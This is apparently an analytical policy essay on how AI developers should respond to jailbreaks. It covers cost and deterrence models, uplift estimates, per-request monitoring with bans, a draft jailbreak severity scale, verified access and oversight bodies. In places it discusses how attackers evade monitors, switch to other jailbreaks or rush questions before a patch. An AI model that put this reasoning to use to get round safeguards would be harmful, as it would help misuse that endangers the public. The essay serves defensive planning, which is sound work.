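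Böhme and Moore (2010) explain waiting differently. In their "iterated weakest link" model, a defender faces several threats and can pay to block each one. The attacker knows which unblocked threat is cheapest to carry out and uses it if it is profitable. The defender knows the attacker's costs only roughly. A static defender must choose all its defences at the start, while a dynamic one can add more after seeing an attack.

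They calculate the best strategy for a $1 million asset that faces 25 threats and loses $25,000 in each attack.

| Defender's uncertainty | Static: defences at the start | Static: rounds with an attack | Dynamic: defences at the start | Dynamic: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

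With some uncertainty, the dynamic defender, which can respond later, builds fewer defences and suffers more attacks than the static defender, which has only one chance. But the dynamic defender spends less on defences it doesn't need, and its return on security spending is 52.8%, compared with 31.2% for the static defender. With a lot of uncertainty, the static defender buys no defences because it can't tell which are worth buying, while the dynamic defender still blocks the most likely threats.

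By this reasoning, the ability to update a guard after release is valuable partly because developers are so unsure which jailbreaks will appear. Waiting also requires that each attack do limited damage. In the model, an attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender can learn from a few without losing most of it. If one attack destroyed the asset, an attack in 6.1% of rounds would be a terrible result, so harm that comes all at once needs different treatment from the steady daily harm in the model.

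Böhme and Moore find that when uncertainty is moderate, sunk costs, which a defender cannot get back, make it worth building more defences at the start. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends their model to security work done before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Testing an AI model for jailbreaks before launch can do both, since it shows the developer where the model is weak and removes the easiest attacks.

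### When attackers switch to another jailbreak

Under the weakest-link model, adding up the harm from separate attack classes is also a problem, because attackers who lose one jailbreak may use another that gives them the same answers. Similarly, when British banks began to require a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card.

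Suppose the same criminals can use any of ten known classes of jailbreak, and do $20,000 of harm a day whichever one they use. Blocking nine classes may prevent no harm, because the criminals can switch to the tenth. Blocking all ten with separate filters prevents $19,000 of harm a day but costs $40,000 a day, so the filters aren't worth it, even though each one would be if its class were the only jailbreak available. Without the filters, a retraining run that fixes all ten classes saves $19,600 a day and pays for itself after 102 days.

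A single guard that handles all ten classes for $4,000 a day is better still, bringing the total cost to $5,000 a day. Retraining against the ten classes would then save $4,600 a day only if it replaced the guard completely. The developer should therefore judge a filter by how much it reduces total misuse, which may be much less than the number of attacks it blocks. Some attackers will switch to other attacks and others will give up, so the benefit probably lies between these cases.

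### Should a developer search more or fix faster?

Attackers may also decide how much effort to put into finding jailbreaks. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the developer first chooses how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws. The attacker sees that choice and decides how hard to search. The attacker gets nothing if the developer finds the flaw first, but an attacker who finds it first benefits until the developer repairs it.

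Let m be the developer's daily rate of discovery and μ its daily rate of repair, so that discovery takes 1/m days on average and repair takes 1/μ. The attacker gains v per day of misuse. Each unit of search effort costs them a and adds k to their own daily rate of discovery. They give up searching if

m × μ ≥ v × k/a.

Otherwise, the chance that they find the flaw first is 1 − √(mμa/(vk)). If an attacker gains $1,000 a day, and each unit of effort costs $400 and adds 0.01 to the daily rate, the right-hand side is 0.025. If the developer takes 20 days on average to discover the flaw, its repair time has the following effect.

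| Average repair time | Chance the attacker finds the flaw first | Expected days of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 55% | 5.5 |
| 5 days | 37% | 1.8 |
| 2 days | 0% | 0 |

Halving the repair time cuts expected misuse by two-thirds, because the attacker also puts less effort into a jailbreak that won't last as long. If the attacker's effort stayed the same, faster repairs would shorten the misuse without making it less likely. The developer could deter the attacker just as well by keeping the ten-day repair time and cutting the time it takes to discover a jailbreak from 20 days to four, since deterrence depends only on the product of the discovery and repair rates.

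Attempts can increase even when a defence is improving. If a repair takes ten days and the developer cuts its discovery time from 50 days to 20, the attacker's best response is to search about 20% harder, but their chance of finding the flaw first still falls from 72% to 55%.

Complete deterrence may cost more than it is worth. Suppose misuse costs the developer $20,000 a day and repairs take ten days. The developer should pay for full deterrence only if adding 0.01 to its daily discovery rate costs $4,000 or less. Between $4,000 and about $8,900, it should raise the rate somewhat and accept some attacks. Above that, it should leave the rate unchanged. These figures apply to one opportunity for attack, so spending that helps against many jailbreaks at once would be easier to justify.

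The game assumes that the attacker knows how good the developer is at finding and fixing flaws, and that there is only one flaw. It also assumes that the attacker gains more with each day of misuse, which isn't true of someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

### Whose harm counts?

Böhme and Moore point out that their model includes only the defender's own costs. Skimping on security may be sensible for a company but bad for everyone else. The same problem affects h, because a developer may pay little or nothing for a crime that someone commits with its model.

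In the first example, the filter is worth paying $4,000 a day for only if the developer expects to bear more than about $4,200 of the $20,000 in daily harm, or 21%. The filter would save a company that bears 10% only $1,900 a day, so the company would leave the attack open, even though the filter would save society as a whole $15,000 a day after its cost. Fines, legal liability and reputational damage all raise the developer's share. A developer can also choose to count the full harm, which in this case would easily justify the filter.

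## Which jailbreaks call for which response?

The cost rules in the last section suit crimes that many people commit every day, but not rare disasters, where nothing may happen for years until one person succeeds. For rare disasters, the choice of response depends on how much help that person needs from the model. A fix can still interrupt a project that takes months and dozens of answers, but it can't stop someone who needed only one answer and already has it.

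### From testers' effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the risk from these longer projects. Its example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer starts by testing its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of such a project. Paid testers try to get answers, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after a given amount of work. An answer gets full marks only if it is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds the time a novice would need to get another account, because actual bans would interrupt the test.

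Fixing jailbreaks quickly can greatly increase the time a novice needs to misuse a model. In one hypothetical test, the developer updates its safeguards after every three successful answers, or every 24 hours. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers for a project and takes ten hours to find each jailbreak. If each jailbreak stops working after three answers, the novice has to find 20 of them, which takes 200 hours, compared with ten hours if the first one keeps working.

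The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI assistant adds to what novices would do without it. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after t days. The uplift is R with the assistant minus R without it.

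Safeguards reduce R by making the project take longer. A novice who needs r answers and can use Q a day takes r/Q days with an unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the novice needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

The table gives an invented example with ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each success. Novices who finish the project have a 10% chance of success, and those who give up have none.

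| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected damage per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | $20 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | $400 million | $380 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | $50 million | $30 million |
| The same, after a universal jailbreak becomes public | 35 | 35% | $350 million | $330 million |

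The safeguards only triple the time needed, but they cut expected damage by 87.5% because most novices give up. If the developer accepts at most $100 million a year of added damage, it can release the model with these safeguards but has to act once the jailbreak becomes public.

### A warning signal for the developer

New jailbreaks keep appearing after release, so the testers keep searching. They can also use jailbreaks from public forums and buy them on the dark web, as a novice might. The developer updates its estimate with each discovery. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a continuous signal of risk. When the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access.

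Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it would be short enough. In it, novices start their projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. With the team's example figures, the risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak, because the projects take time. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which is doubtful if the news reports it.

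Another assumption in the model is that novices can use only a fixed number of answers a day. That is plausible for questions that come up during laboratory work, but someone who expects the jailbreak to be patched quickly could ask all the predictable questions on the first day. The team acknowledges that its method is hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm, and leaves very fast threats as an open problem.

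The dollar figures depend heavily on expert guesses. With 50 attempts a year instead of ten, the guarded assistant in the example would add $150 million of damage and exceed the limit. The relative change is more reliable, because the jailbreak multiplies the added damage by 11 however many attempts there are. A developer can therefore recognise a serious deterioration even if it doesn't trust the dollar figures.

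### Catching the attacker without blocking every request

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers can prevent catastrophic misuse even if their models remain fairly easy to jailbreak. If a harmful project needs many answers from the model, the developer has many chances to catch the attacker and needs to do so only once before the project is finished.

Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of flagging each harmful request, human experts review what it flags, and the developer then bans the user and informs the police. Used as a filter, this monitor would miss 95% of harmful requests. But it would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching someone who makes 100 requests. That chance falls to 64% for 20 requests and 14% for three.

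The proposed response to biological weapons jailbreaks is to remove most biology from the general model's training data and offer a separate, more expensive biology model to customers who prove their identity. Without identity checks, a banned attacker could open another account. A reseller sold access to Claude for $4, which suggests that getting back in can be cheap.

Cybercrime calls for a different response. Tens of thousands of people may already hack for a living, and a model helps them mainly by making their work cheaper. Answering a single harmful request usually adds little damage, so the developer can miss more of them. But the developer can't remove the model's hacking skills without also removing much of its ability to program. The developer could start without identity checks, estimate the total damage from misuse, and add the checks if the damage grows too large.

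The 99.4% figure assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, but a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may get past it every time. If one attacker in ten has such a jailbreak, the chance of catching a random attacker falls below 90%. Even at 99.4%, about 1.2 out of 200 attackers would finish their projects on average. Once the developer has several serious cases under investigation, it could close the biology service or strengthen its monitoring.

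The argument is weakest for future models that could give a dangerous answer to a single broad question. Bans also hurt honest users. A student working on vaccines might look suspicious, lose access and move to a competitor with weaker checks. The risk of losing such users gives every company a reason to be lenient.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports can't build a risk model for each one, so it needs a quicker way to rank them. In July 2026, after the government's order against Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

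| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Adds nothing | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
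| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The first axis is about skill in hacking, and the third is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak could be very useful to expert hackers but so awkward to use that few of them could get it to work.

Staff add the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0. They can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it for the reasons mentioned earlier, such as the lack of a quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed problem. This rule stops a company from lowering an inconvenient result, but the company still assigns the four scores and could understate the problem there.

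The rule allows a later assessment to give a lower rating. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating falls to zero once ordinary scanners detect the flaw. The drawback is that a jailbreak's rating also falls when attackers get equally powerful tools elsewhere, even though the world has become more dangerous.

Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A dangerous but obscure technique may get the same total as a milder one that is already public. The obscure technique may call for months of monitoring, and the public one for a filter that day. A developer that sees only the level would treat them alike, so reports should include all four scores.

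### What a severity rating leaves out

Software security has a widely used severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating the mistakes people made with it. CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be, but doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies, and now uses a decision method that takes more context into account.

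The draft jailbreak scale similarly doesn't account for where a model is deployed, though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a chatbot that answers customers' questions. It also has no axis for whether criminals are using the technique, which a developer could often learn from its own logs. A separate estimate of how likely attackers are to use the jailbreak in the next month would help the developer decide what to fix first. Software security teams already use such forecasts.

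Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale used to judge their own products. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, which is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author has a stake in this as a founding member of the OWASP project, but the companies have a conflict of interest regardless of who would replace them.

The industry has continued to develop its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style system in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like the July draft. The July draft does not appear to set response deadlines, so a developer could rate a jailbreak as critical without having to fix it by any particular date.

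### Five kinds of jailbreak

The response should depend on what the jailbreak unlocks, how quickly someone could do harm with it and whether a filter can stop it.

| Jailbreak | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor bypass | Wait | Add it to the next planned retraining |
| Narrow but harmful | Filter | Add it to the next planned retraining |
| Universal, with a quick filter | Filter, and block the subject until the filter is ready if a few answers could be disastrous | Add it to the next planned retraining |
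| Universal, without a quick filter | Restrict the subject to verified users, or withdraw the model | Retrain as soon as possible |
| Any of these, in a model with public weights | Filter the copies that companies host | Protect the likely targets |

The false positives from a new filter against a minor bypass can easily do more harm than the misuse it prevents. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique was a minor bypass. The developer should still keep the prompt and test it on every new model, because the same bypass may enable much more harm in a more capable model.

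A narrow harmful jailbreak is often easier to filter, because the developer can target the specific behaviour without blocking a whole subject. But a filter can't retract answers the model has already given. If someone has used the jailbreak to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer should also tell the software's maker, since repairing the flaw protects people from everyone who knows about it.

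The right response to a universal jailbreak depends mostly on how long the attacker's project takes. A novice who needs 60 answers and can use two a day will have only 20 if the developer ships a filter after ten days. If the novice needed only three answers, the filter would come more than a week too late. For subjects where so few answers could be enough, the developer should send every request to a weaker model until the filter is ready, as Anthropic did with most biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It should also search its stored conversations for earlier uses of the jailbreak.

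Sometimes no quick filter will work, for example because the jailbreak exploits an ability that the developer can't block without ruining the product. The repair may then take months, and the developer has to limit access in the meantime.

### Verified access and withdrawal

Restricting a subject to verified users helps when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. In its July document, Anthropic said that for high-risk security work, the difference between attack and defence lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it trusted.

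Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a system, introduced in October, that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models with less blocking. For everyone else, the models still block most cybersecurity work. If a new jailbreak appears, a developer with such a programme can tighten the public filter without taking the models away from approved defenders.

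Verifying users takes staff time and may exclude small organisations. A criminal can also steal an approved account, so the developer still needs to monitor verified users. Setting up a verification programme is far easier before an emergency than during one, as Anthropic found when the government restricted Fable 5 by nationality.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops all new misuse of it, but also all legitimate use. Suppose a jailbreak creates a 0.01% chance each day of a disaster that costs $10 billion, so the expected harm is $1 million a day. Restricting the topic the jailbreak exposes to verified users prevents 90% of that harm and costs $200,000 a day in lost use. Withdrawing the whole model prevents all of the harm but costs $5 million a day.

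Restriction is by far the best choice here, with a total cost of $300,000 a day. Withdrawal becomes cheaper only when the expected harm exceeds $48 million a day, equivalent to a 0.48% daily chance of the disaster. A developer might reasonably withdraw the model at a lower risk than that, because it can restore the service later but can't undo a disaster. Withdrawing the model for a few hours, while staff find out what the jailbreak does, is also much easier to justify than withdrawing it for several weeks.

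### Models with public weights

If anyone can download a model's weights, most of these responses stop working. Users can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters. The developer can't ban them, withdraw their copies or make them switch to a retrained version. Companies that host the model can still filter requests, but this stops little beyond casual misuse.

The main decision therefore comes before release. Since some users will remove the safeguards, the developer has to ask whether the model would be acceptable without any. If not, it can keep the weights private until society has better defences. Clymer and colleagues note that such defences can be part of an argument for releasing a model. In their uplift model, protecting power stations or repairing software makes an attack less likely to succeed or less damaging if it does, whichever AI system the attacker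 uses.

If a downloadable model gives attackers the same help as a jailbroken private model, the jailbreak adds little to what they can do, and it will score lower on both the uplift model and the severity scale. The private model's developer can then justifiably loosen its filters, but only for abilities that the downloadable model actually has.

A poorly guarded hosted model has a similar effect. In FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, compared with an estimated $14,000 or more for the two strongest models. An attacker whose task any of the four could perform will choose one that is cheap to jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard of defences that other developers already use.

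### Who should decide?

Developers have the logs, know their own filters and can act within hours, so they are well placed to handle ordinary jailbreaks. They already cooperate to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the information the Forum's members may share with each other. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to future models that substantially advance what AI can do, according to Quartz (2026).

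A developer pays to fix a jailbreak, while other people suffer most of the harm if it does nothing. Admitting to a serious jailbreak also makes the developer look bad. For these reasons, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. Their proposed clearinghouse would also notify the government and give developers a limited period to fix the problem before publication.

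In June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on other companies' models. Such tests could have shown, before the Fable 5 order, whether weaker models gave the same help.

CNAS would judge a jailbreak's severity by how widely it works, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people can get the technique, and what CNAS calls depth. A deep jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or while the model carries out a task by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, though it matters a great deal for cyberattacks that take hundreds of steps. The government's response would range from having the jailbreak patched to limiting access to verified users and, at the extreme, ending public access. The government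 could also help likely targets protect themselves.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 US policy proposal, would give the government a larger role. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. This would deal with developers that neglect their safeguards. But a hazard level describes a model over a long period, and a new jailbreak can change the risk overnight, so the government would still need something like CNAS's process for emergencies.

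The case for outside control is strongest when the decision is whether to withdraw a model, because the company would lose the model's revenue while the public bears most of the risk of keeping it available. For a minor bypass, a government review would probably take longer than the fix and cost more than the damage the bypass could cause.

Any of these bodies could also set deadlines. CNAS asks for a swifter response to higher risks but gives no number of days. The bodies could use the uplift model to choose one, since the fix has to arrive before the estimated risk passes the agreed limit. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, that would allow up to three months for a project that takes a novice a long time. If a jailbreak could lead to disaster within a few days, no realistic deadline would be short enough, so the developer would have to restrict access before fixing it.
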